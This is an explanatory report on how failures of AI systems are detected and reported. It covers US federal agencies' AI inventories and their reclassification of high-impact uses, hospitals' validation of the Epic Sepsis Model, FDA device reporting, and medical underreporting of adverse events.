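Agencies left some of the 44 changes unexplained. They moved 16 of these uses into a category called "presumed high-impact but not high-impact", for which OMB required a written justification. They moved the other 28 straight to "not high-impact", which required none, and 18 of those entries gave no reason. Even the required justifications were often generic. Across the whole inventory, the 109 entries that justified their place in the presumed category used only 69 different texts. All 32 of the Justice Department's justifications used the same sentence, which restated the definition.

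Once a use loses the label, OMB's rules no longer require the agency to monitor it or offer people an appeal. The agency may still do both, but it doesn't have to report this in the inventory. Wrongly removing the label can therefore make later failures less likely to surface, including those that would have revealed the mistake.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year from the 2025 memo to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 of them how they had responded and published the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

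Veterans Affairs said it had complied. Its updated inventory filled in nine previously blank fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help staff review colonoscopy results and breast exams. The department moved four other high-impact uses back to an earlier stage or retired them, so the requirements no longer applied.

The Energy Department had two deployed high-impact uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It reclassified both as "not high-impact". Energy also had the only active waiver that FedScoop described, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. Energy had classed this tool as not high-impact, so the tool did not need a waiver.

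Among other agencies, the Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring plans as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records system and had not yet met all the requirements for its one remaining deployed high-impact use. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had posted no update and did not respond to FedScoop.

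Homeland Security, which had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, published its update in July. It had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and filled in most of the safeguard sections. It also made some stranger changes, which FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) set out:

- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, gave no reason, and erased the safeguard entries it had already completed.
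- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", although the department said the tool had been operational since September 2025. It deleted the safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress".
- The department removed the entry for AskTSA, an assistant that had helped airport security staff sort public queries since December 2024.
- It retired four uses, including ICE's Hurricane Score and the tool for screening job applicants.
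- It raised one use to high-impact, a screening tool called Answer Engine, and described its safeguards.

### Correction or avoidance

These changes could mean that the system was working. A deadline makes people reread old entries, some of which will be wrong. Energy had a reasonable case for its two Copilot uses, since a general office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. A department that retires a weak tool when required to defend it in writing has done what the rules intended. Homeland Security also raised the label on one entry and admitted that an immigration translation tool had been in use since June 2025, though neither step made its record look better. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who criticised many of the changes, still credited the department with revisiting its inventory.

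The less generous explanation is that some officials changed the label to avoid the work. A high-impact label brings seven obligations and the threat of having to switch the system off, while a lower one brings almost none. Agencies also had little reason to use waivers if they could relabel a use with less effort, because the chief AI officer must justify each waiver in writing and report it to OMB within 30 days. When an agency decides that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, OMB requires it to publish a summary and justification of the decision where the law allows. The border agency's entry for its mobile identity tool contained no such justification.

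In Brookings' matching, four times as many uses lost a risk label as gained one. This could be a sign of avoidance, but honest officials applying a new definition for the first time might produce the same ratio, particularly if their predecessors had labelled doubtful cases as risky to be safe.

The two cases hardest to explain as corrections are both at Homeland Security. Customs and Border Protection deleted completed safeguard entries when it changed a label, though changing the label didn't require that. ICE's plate reader had been running for about ten months when it was listed as a pilot again, and OMB exempts only pilots of limited scale and duration. The department may have good explanations for both, but it published none.

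Whether ICE's retirement of Hurricane Score counts as catching a failure depends on the reason, which the inventory doesn't give. The tool rated people in immigration proceedings from one to five on how likely they were to abscond, and ICE had used it since February 2019. Its 2024 entry listed two risks, false positives and bias. Das and colleagues found that the 2025 entry listed only false positives, and that the answer about appeals had changed from saying there was an established process to saying the law ruled one out. By July 2026 ICE had retired the tool. If staff had discovered that it scored people wrongly, that was a genuine detection, although it took seven years. They may instead have retired it because the paperwork was due. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended.

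### Tools missing from the list

A chief AI officer cannot classify or monitor a tool that nobody has reported. In 2023, 15 of 20 agency inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data, according to a GAO review that Das and colleagues cite. Stanford researchers later read agencies' plans for complying with the 2024 memo and found that nearly half did not explain how the agencies would make their inventories comprehensive.

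The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is the best-documented example of how AI tools get left out of inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the agency's internal inventory, which grew from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. Some of that growth came from late listing, as the IRS had begun 43 uses before August 2022 but did not list them until 2023 or later. In November 2022, it started work on a tool that looks for possible insider threats among users of its computer systems, but it did not list the tool until June 2025. The IRS counts a use as begun when managers approve resources for it, so some of these tools may not have been running during the delay.

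IRS officials blamed omissions from the agency's AI inventory on changing definitions and the time it took to tell staff about the rules. Some AI was also missed because it came through contractors. ID.me used AI, including biometric technology, to verify taxpayers' identities for the IRS, but officials said they had not known that AI was part of the service. The inventory also left out AI tools that the agency's criminal investigators had for gathering online information to build cases. Officials knew that the IRS had rules on AI but did not realise that they covered contractors' tools. As of May 2025, procurement officials had not reviewed all of the agency's existing contracts for AI. An official who tried keyword searches thought they would be feasible, and the IRS already had software that should be able to search the full text of contracts.

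One entry can also hide several uses. The IRS built a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to find returns at risk of noncompliance. The IRS listed all three applications in one entry. GAO wanted them listed separately because a model can bring different risks in a new setting, but IRS officials argued that the goal was similar. GAO has the better argument for detection, because a monitoring record that combines all three applications may not reveal that the model is picking the wrong returns in one unit.

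The IRS had an AI governance team whose job was to find these problems. The team had created a quality checklist and reviewed entries with the owners of AI projects. In 2025 the team said it had lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. It stopped the quality reviews and began to accept entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. GAO found 62 entries with at least one quality problem. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, and in February 2026 it brought back expert review for high-impact uses.

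The public list left out more than half of the agency's AI uses in June 2025, because 65 of the 126 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research. The list also didn't show that the team checking it had nearly disappeared.

### One assistant in 37 agencies

Agencies describe their most common AI tools in the least detail. In 2024 OMB asked about ordinary commercial AI within each entry. For 2025 it moved the question to a separate file, in which each agency stated whether it used commercial AI for any of 20 common tasks, such as summarising a long report. Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies in this file named Microsoft Copilot. OMB did not ask in this file who used the AI, on what data, for which decisions, or who checked the results.

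Some agencies also described particular uses of Copilot in the main inventory. GovExec counted 102 of these, which are probably a small fraction of what staff do with it. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said more than three-quarters of the major agencies had given at least one leading chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

Copilot generated a fictitious football match for West Midlands Police. An American official could repeat that kind of error in a briefing on a visa policy or a public event, and the agency's inventory would still contain only a "yes" beside the task of searching for information. Listing every employee's queries in the inventory would be absurd, but an agency could log the queries and sample them.

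OMB can still use the commercial file to identify which agencies to warn when a product has a fault. A fault in Copilot, for example, could affect all 37 agencies at once, making it a common-cause failure. The main inventory can be used the same way for other products. GovExec found 25 uses of Anthropic's Claude, mostly at the State Department and Health and Human Services, and the administration later ordered agencies to stop using the company's software. Anyone carrying out such an order, or a safety recall, needs to know which agencies use the product, and agencies that failed to list it would be hard to reach.

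### A list of uses contains no failures

An inventory helps people look for failures by listing uses of AI they wouldn't otherwise know to ask about. An oversight officer can then ask for a system's logs, and an outside auditor can ask why a system has no test results.

An inventory entry records almost nothing about how the system performs. Das and colleagues reproduce all 36 fields of the 2025 inventory, and none covers how many errors the agency found or who found them. For high-impact uses, one field covers whether the agency monitors the system, but an agency could answer yes whether it monitors badly or catches a fault every week. Homeland Security's entry for a model that assesses airline passengers lists false positives, false negatives and bias among its risks, but includes no explanation of how anyone would notice a dangerous passenger the model had missed.

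The inventory also doesn't record how often each system is used. The IRS listed 13 voice bots and chatbots that answered taxpayers' questions in June 2025. According to GAO, the bots handled more than 5 million sessions during the 2024 filing season and almost 25 million a year later. If the bots gave a seriously wrong answer once in 10,000 sessions, the number of wrong answers would have risen from about 500 to nearly 2,500 without any change to the bots' inventory entries.

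Nobody can tell from the inventories how many failures chief AI officers catch. An agency that lists many high-impact uses with full entries may have an alert officer or more dangerous systems. An agency may list none because its systems are safe or because its officer has not looked.

### What OMB did with the gaps

OMB reads entries from across agencies, so it can compare them in a way that no single officer can. It could notice that two offices had labelled PATTERN differently, or that 32 entries shared one sentence. It also has the authority to follow up, because the 2025 memo requires agencies to be ready to report their safeguards to OMB in the inventory, in periodic reviews or on request.

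Clearer questions and instructions from OMB brought some unreported AI tools to light. In 2024, agencies did not say who had developed the system in about one in five of the entries that required an answer. After OMB reworded the question, that share fell below 3 per cent. Criminal investigators at the IRS found the 2025 instructions clearer about commercial tools and planned to add seven missing uses.

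But OMB also removed questions that would have helped people judge the risk. In 2024, it asked agencies whether a risky system could act without direct human involvement and how well they had documented their systems. Agencies reported complete documentation for only 17.2 per cent of that year's entries. OMB asked neither question in 2025, so nobody can use that year's inventory to tell whether documentation has improved.

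OMB published the combined file on 14 April 2026, eleven days after the deadline for the safeguards, with the blanks still in it. The file does not distinguish answers that agencies failed to give from answers that were still coming. It also lacks identification numbers for 704 entries, so tracking those systems from year to year means matching names and descriptions. OMB may have pressed agencies privately about the gaps, which the public files would not show. The public questions came from researchers, campaigners and reporters. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had been happening between April and July with the Homeland Security uses that had no safeguard information, since OMB's rules required agencies to stop any use that did not comply.

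OMB has the same conflict as the officers it supervises, because in its 2025 memo it tells agencies both to speed up their use of AI and to control the risks. When Ueland discussed the new inventory in public, he welcomed how quickly agencies could now get the latest technology. If OMB counts new uses as progress, it has less reason to ask why some have no test results.

Das and colleagues recommend permanent identification numbers, a stated reason for every change of label, and separate codes for the different kinds of missing answer. These would make the inventory much easier to audit. To make it useful for detecting failures, OMB would also have to ask how often each high-impact system ran, how many serious errors the agency confirmed, and who first noticed them. To answer, an agency would have to check the system's outputs against what happened, which takes far more work than listing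 the system.

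## What hospitals found when they tested AI on their own patients

Some American hospitals have checked an AI system's outputs against what later happened to their patients. They have most often studied the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with the electronic health records that Epic Systems sells to more than half of US hospitals. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. The model gives every patient a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The patient's record later shows whether doctors diagnosed or treated sepsis, so a hospital can count the model's missed cases and false alarms more easily than most other users of AI can.

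### One hospital checks a national product

Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in 2018 and 2019. They defined sepsis by combining federal surveillance criteria with diagnostic codes, which counted only if the patient also had signs of inflammation and organ damage within six hours of each other. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 per cent.

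They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67 per cent, while raising alerts in 6,971 stays. Only about 12 per cent of those alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Re-examining patients at every alert to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours would have taken 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation.

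Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, a co-author, said Epic's own analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers excluded scores from after that point, because an alert is little use to a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics. A central tester who accepted Epic's definitions could have repeated its analysis correctly and confirmed its figures.

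The model also added little to what clinicians already noticed. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, but Healthcare Innovation reports that 60 per cent of the patients it missed got theirs on time anyway. These figures imply that the model flagged about 39 per cent of the patients whom clinicians treated promptly but only 21 per cent of those they did not, which made it a poor backup.

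*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024), which describes a later study of 77,000 adults at the same health system, suggests why. It reports that the model had an AUC of 0.87 when researchers used its scores from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for patients suspected of having a serious infection. The model seems to have relied on signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis. The hospital had already stored the scores, so the researchers only had to extract and analyse them. But an oversight officer who did the obvious analysis, using scores from the whole stay, would have concluded that the model was excellent.

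### A better version, with different results at each site

These results are now mostly out of date, because Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital can train on its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, using the threshold that would catch 60 per cent of cases at each one.

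| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Epic's own tests had produced AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its figures were a fair guide to how well the model ranks patients, though a poor one to where to set the alert threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the patients it caught at 14.

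Some of the study's methods probably make the model look better than it is. Epic advises ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that period. At Michigan these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases, and counting them as misses would lower the share caught from 60 to about 42 per cent. The definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so it excluded untreated cases. Because the alerts were live, they could have prompted some of the orders that the researchers counted as evidence of sepsis. This effect was probably small, since sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived.

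Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, avoided that problem by running the second version for more than five months in 2024 with its scores hidden from clinicians. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared those scores with the outcomes of 198,494 visits. Under three standard definitions of sepsis, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition Wong and colleagues used, the AUC was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when the researchers kept only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, another test for sepsis. Wong and colleagues saw only a small drop in a similar check. The second version may therefore still depend on doctors' suspicions at some hospitals.

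The first version was not withdrawn after the fault was found. In August 2025, four years after the original Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still used it, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version.

### Why the same product performs differently

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version of the Epic sepsis model, with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than a coin toss) to 0.83. The results vary partly because hospitals treat different patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient visits. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or multiple illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell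 apart from other problems in very sick people.

Working practices also affect the model's results. In the four-site study, the share of sepsis cases in the unscored first hour ranged from 10 per cent at Emory to 30 per cent at Michigan, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can take and process blood. The model also seems better at spotting infections patients arrive with than those they catch in hospital. At Emory 72 per cent of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39 per cent at Michigan.

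Even if a model worked equally well everywhere, the share of its alerts that were right would still change with prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. If the model catches a share *q* of cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of other patients, and the prevalence is *p*, then

*share of alerts that are right = (q × p) / (q × p + f × (1 − p))*

At one threshold, the model at Mass General Brigham caught 82.4 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 19.3 per cent of other patients. The table applies those rates to 10,000 visits at each type of hospital in the system, using the prevalence Dutta and colleagues found there. Critical access hospitals are small and usually remote.

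| Type of hospital | Prevalence | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 3.9% | 321 | 1,855 | 15% |
| Community | 2.3% | 190 | 1,886 | 9% |
| Critical access | 0.9% | 74 | 1,913 | 4% |

Staff at the academic hospital would examine about seven patients for each case they found, and staff at the critical access hospital about 27. Dutta and colleagues' actual results show the same pattern. The AUC was almost identical at the three types of hospital, but a measure of how often flags are right across all thresholds was 0.25 at the academic hospitals and 0.12 at the critical access ones. Reporting only the AUC would have hidden that difference from the critical access hospitals, which most needed to know about it.

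The share of alerts that are correct depends on more than how common sepsis is. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a larger share of MetroHealth's alerts were correct, because the model wrongly flagged 4 per cent of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth and 17 per cent at Michigan.

### Which hospitals check

In the journal *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* that 65 per cent of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those users, 61 per cent had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias.

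Local checking became more common the next year. The share of users checking all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63 to 71 per cent, and for bias from 44 to 57 per cent, according to a brief from ONC, the federal health department's technology office. In 2024, 58 per cent monitored all or most of their models after introducing them. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that 47 per cent of users did all three for most of their models, while 33 per cent did none of them consistently.

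These are hospitals' own answers, usually from the chief information officer, and only about half of hospitals responded in 2024. Of the respondents that used AI, 15 per cent did not know whether anyone had checked its accuracy. A hospital could also truthfully say it had checked accuracy even if its analysis was as misleading as the one that gave Michigan an AUC of 0.87.

In the 2024 survey, hospitals also reported who was accountable for evaluating the models. The most common answer, at 66 per cent, was a committee or task force for predictive AI, while 55 per cent named a designated senior executive, the nearest equivalent to an oversight officer. More than 55 per cent of hospitals checked most of their models for accuracy, so some evidently do this without such an executive.

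Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had built their own models, belonged to a larger system or had high profit margins. Hospitals that did not test may have lacked money or technical staff, underestimated the harm or assumed nobody required testing, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

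More money and staff would only partly solve the problem for rural hospitals. Many also have too few patients to adapt or maintain models, according to the American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026). Low patient numbers limit testing too. In Massachusetts, the two critical access hospitals averaged 51 sepsis cases each in more than five months, enough to estimate the share of cases the model catches only to within about 10 percentage points. The academic hospitals averaged almost 1,700 cases each, enough to estimate it to within about two points.

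Generative AI, which writes text such as draft replies to patients, is spreading before many hospitals have these habits. Everson and colleagues found that 28 per cent of hospitals that used models without consistent checks already had generative AI in their records systems in 2024. Among hospitals that did all three checks, 40 per cent had it, but another 40 per cent were still planning to introduce it within a year. Experience with sepsis scores may not transfer well, because hospitals cannot compare a draft reply with a later diagnosis.

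### What reaches the federal regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) centrally reviews AI products that count as medical devices. It clears or approves them before sale and had authorised 950 by August 2024. Once they are on sale, it relies heavily on reports from manufacturers, importers and hospitals, which must tell it about certain deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. The reports go into a database called MAUDE.

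Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports, so more than half of the devices must have had none. They also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 per cent of the events, which is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which the four product types with the most reports account for 82 per cent.

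The two products with the most reports are not necessarily the most dangerous. Their makers may report more diligently, and MAUDE does not record how often people use each device, so its counts cannot be converted into failure rates. A platform for monitoring patients' hearts remotely had only two reports, but in both an emergency alert had failed to reach the right people. Many events probably go unreported, as happens with harmful reactions to drugs.

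The reports that do arrive often lack basic facts. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 32 per cent had no date, and 30 per cent omitted the reporter's occupation. Reports on other devices had smaller gaps. Without a location, the FDA cannot use the database to see whether a product is failing at one hospital or at all of them. The death and injury labels can also mislead. Callers told the manufacturer that both of the recorded deaths had nothing to do with the device, and one recorded injury followed an analyst's mistake.

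Better forms would fix some of this, but case reports are a poor way to find faults in predictions. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80 per cent chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. No single result is clearly a malfunction, since one in five patients with that score should not have the disease. Someone can see the fault only by comparing all the predictions with the diagnoses, as the Michigan researchers did for sepsis. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it, and they have no duty to report that.

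Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on how well their devices perform and any changes in how and where they are used. These updates would give the FDA some of the information it needs to find such faults, but manufacturers would need hospitals' records to supply it.

### Shared laboratories or local tests

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose backers include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and Duke Health, proposed a different central approach, a national network of "assurance laboratories" that would test health AI for others. The hospital surveys support this idea because many hospitals cannot test the products they buy. A laboratory could also combine data on patients from many small hospitals that each have too few cases alone.

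*Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) argues for local testing on the grounds that hospitals' patients, data and needs differ too much for a general evaluation. It also argues that most failures of prediction in health care arise because a model is used on different patients from those it was tested on. The sepsis results support this for alert thresholds and false alarms, since no laboratory could have worked these out for Emory from Michigan's patients. But the first version's apparent dependence on doctors' suspicions came from its design, so a laboratory with records from a few hospitals could have found that fault and warned every customer.

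Some politicians and federal officials objected that the laboratories would give established companies power over their competitors. At a congressional hearing in May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said she saw signs of an "attempt at regulatory capture", according to Gizmodo. Two federal officials left their observer seats on CHAI's board that July. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups to join, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. He and Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* that the government would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories.

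This objection, like Ball's objections to a central regulator, is weaker against laboratories that only publish results. It also does not help a rural hospital that cannot do its own testing.

CHAI had certified two laboratories by October 2025 but has since abandoned the plan. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* criticises it for changing approach without explaining what happened to earlier projects. Six months after dropping the laboratories, CHAI announced that it would replace them with a list of vetted companies that offer AI governance tools, according to DistilINFO. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that CHAI has also worked with the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, on guidance and playbooks for hospitals seeking the commission's certification in responsible use of AI.

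The four-site sepsis study took another approach. Each health system analysed its own patients using the same definitions and measures, and the researchers pooled the results without sharing patient data between sites. This produced four local thresholds and one comparison of the two versions, without a national laboratory or a separate method at every hospital. But all four systems were large and had their own researchers. To use this method, a hospital with 51 sepsis cases would need to borrow analysts and have its results combined with those of similar hospitals.

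## How much reaches a central collector in medicine and aviation

A central body that cannot look at local records depends on local staff to report what went wrong. Public databases of AI incidents are too new for anyone to know how much they miss, but medical researchers have measured underreporting for decades. They find harmful events by a more thorough method, such as reading patients' records, and then count how many of those events staff had reported.

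### Reactions to medicines

Drug regulators ask doctors, pharmacists and patients to report suspected side effects once a medicine is on sale. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared such reports with the reactions found by intensive monitoring. The median under-reporting rate was 94 per cent, so about one reaction in 17 reached a local, regional or national reporting system.

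In the middle half of the studies, the share of reactions that were reported ranged from 2 to 18 per cent. This variation may do more damage than the low average. If a regulator received 20 reports of a reaction from one region and 180 of a reaction from another, the two reactions could be equally common.

Staff did not reliably report the serious cases either. In five hospital studies, the median under-reporting rate for serious reactions was still 95 per cent. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85 per cent. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4 per cent reached the national programme. But it also cites a study at one Australian centre where 71.6 per cent of patients with severe skin reactions had a report.

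These figures are higher than the 0.5 per cent reporting rate assumed in the earlier example of 200 deployers. If 6 per cent of the 100 failures reached the collector, it could expect six reports a year and would have about a 94 per cent chance of receiving the three it needs to recognise a pattern. At 2 per cent, the chance would be about 32 per cent. A central collector can therefore find a built-in fault even with reporting as poor as medicine's, provided it can tell that the reports describe the same fault.

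### Harm that hospitals do not record

An event can also go unreported inside the hospital where it happens. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), started with 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. All were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Nurses and coders screened the records, and doctors reviewed 420 cases and found 302 harmful events. Hospitals answered questions about 293 of these events. Their reporting systems had captured 40 of the 293 (14 per cent), including two of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability.

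The true share may be somewhat higher, because the inspectors asked for reports roughly two years after the events and hospitals may have lost or withheld some. The managers thought staff had not considered 62 per cent of all the events reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25 per cent were of a type that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

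Staff had reported every fall in the sample but only one of the 17 events involving catheters. A fall is sudden and visible, while an infection develops over days. AI failures probably differ in the same way. An agent that deletes a shared folder is like a fall, while a hiring tool that slightly underrates some applicants every week is like an infection.

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three methods of detecting adverse events, using the same 795 patient records from three large American hospitals. In the first, nurses and pharmacists searched each record for "triggers", such as an abnormal test result or a dose of an antidote, and investigated when they found one. A doctor then checked their conclusions. The second was a search of billing codes for signs of harm, and the third was the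 hospitals' voluntary reporting.

| Events found | Record review | Billing codes | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 354 | 35 | 4 |
| Three most severe categories | 26 | 5 | 2 |
| Deaths | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The "ten times" in the title compares record review with billing codes. Record review found 354 events and voluntary reports found 4, a ratio of about 89 to 1. More than half of the events were in the mildest category, temporary harm that needed treatment, although the paper calls the events serious. In the three most severe categories, record review found about five times as many events as billing codes did, and the two methods found the same number of deaths.

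All three hospitals had strong safety programmes, so voluntary reporting did badly even where managers had invested in it. Every author had some tie to the institute that developed the trigger method and helped pay for the study. However, a separate, more detailed review at one of the hospitals supported the result. The trigger method identified 94.9 per cent of the patients whom that review found to have been harmed, the billing codes identified 5.8 per cent, and voluntary reports identified none.

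An oversight officer could search AI logs for triggers instead of reading every session. For example, the officer could review sessions in which a user reverses an agent's change or a customer asks three times for a human.

### Better detection, little reporting

A newer federal study suggests that hospitals now find more of the harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, traced events among Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals captured 94 of the 266 events (35 per cent) and missed 49 per cent. The inspectors could not tell what happened to the rest.

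Hospitals may have improved mainly by looking for harm rather than by persuading staff to report it. They most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54 per cent) or monitoring patients in real time (40 per cent). Narrow definitions were still a problem, since staff had not considered 46 per cent of the missed events to be harm. The inspectors had enough information about how hospitals responded to 48 of the captured events. Of those 48, hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes after 11.

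Hospitals reported far fewer events to anyone outside. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), the rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to the federal government or a state, and they reported five of those 15. With so few cases, the true share of required events that hospitals report could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 62 per cent. Hospitals told states about only one of the eight events that state rules covered. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death and two had caused permanent harm.

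Hospitals also reported seven events voluntarily. In all, 12 of the 266 events (about 5 per cent) are known to have reached an outside body, close to Hazell and Shakir's figure. The inspectors could not count reports to patient safety organisations, which the law keeps confidential, so the real figure may be higher.

Some events went unreported because hospitals misunderstood the rules. One hospital did not report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but the inspectors' doctors found that it had developed more than three days after admission. A legal duty to report can do even less about harm that nobody has noticed. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems*, based on the 2008 patients, attributes low reporting to states mainly to hospitals' failure to identify the events.

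### What pooled reports can still reveal

Despite these losses, central collectors receive many reports. The FDA used to process about 6 million a year in seven databases, including MAUDE, the medical device database. It launched a single replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, on 11 March 2026, and planned to move device reports into it by the end of May. The new system publishes reports in real time, but Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that its launch did not change what companies must submit. The system may therefore help people find patterns sooner without reducing the number of unreported events.

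To find patterns, analysts often use the proportional reporting ratio. This compares how large a share of one drug's reports mention a particular reaction with the share for all other drugs:

*proportional reporting ratio = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]*

Suppose a drug has 200 reports, 20 of which describe liver damage, and all other drugs have 50,000 reports, 500 of which do.

| | Liver reports | Other reports | Total |
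|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 49,500 | 50,000 |

Liver damage makes up 10 per cent of this drug's reports and 1 per cent of other drugs' reports, so the ratio is 10. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2 deserves attention if there are three or more reports and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

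The ratio can stay accurate despite severe under-reporting. If people report only 6 per cent of reactions, but at the same rate for every drug and every kind of reaction, both shares stay the same and so does the ratio. No single doctor could calculate it, because it requires reports on other drugs from many other places.

However, the ratio is only a signal that someone should investigate. It does not give the rate of liver damage, because it leaves out how many people took the drug. Twenty reported cases would be one in 500 among 10,000 patients and one in 500,000 among 10 million, but the ratio would be 10 either way. A drug can also get a higher ratio by causing fewer other problems. If this one had 30 other reports instead of 180, its ratio would rise to 40 with no more cases of liver damage.

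Uneven reporting also distorts the ratio. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes a notoriety effect, in which reports of a newly identified reaction increase. If publicity had multiplied this drug's liver reports by five, the ratio would have been about 2.2 without the publicity. Other drugs can mask a problem. If another drug added 1,500 liver reports to the comparison group, the ratio would fall from 10 to about 2.6.

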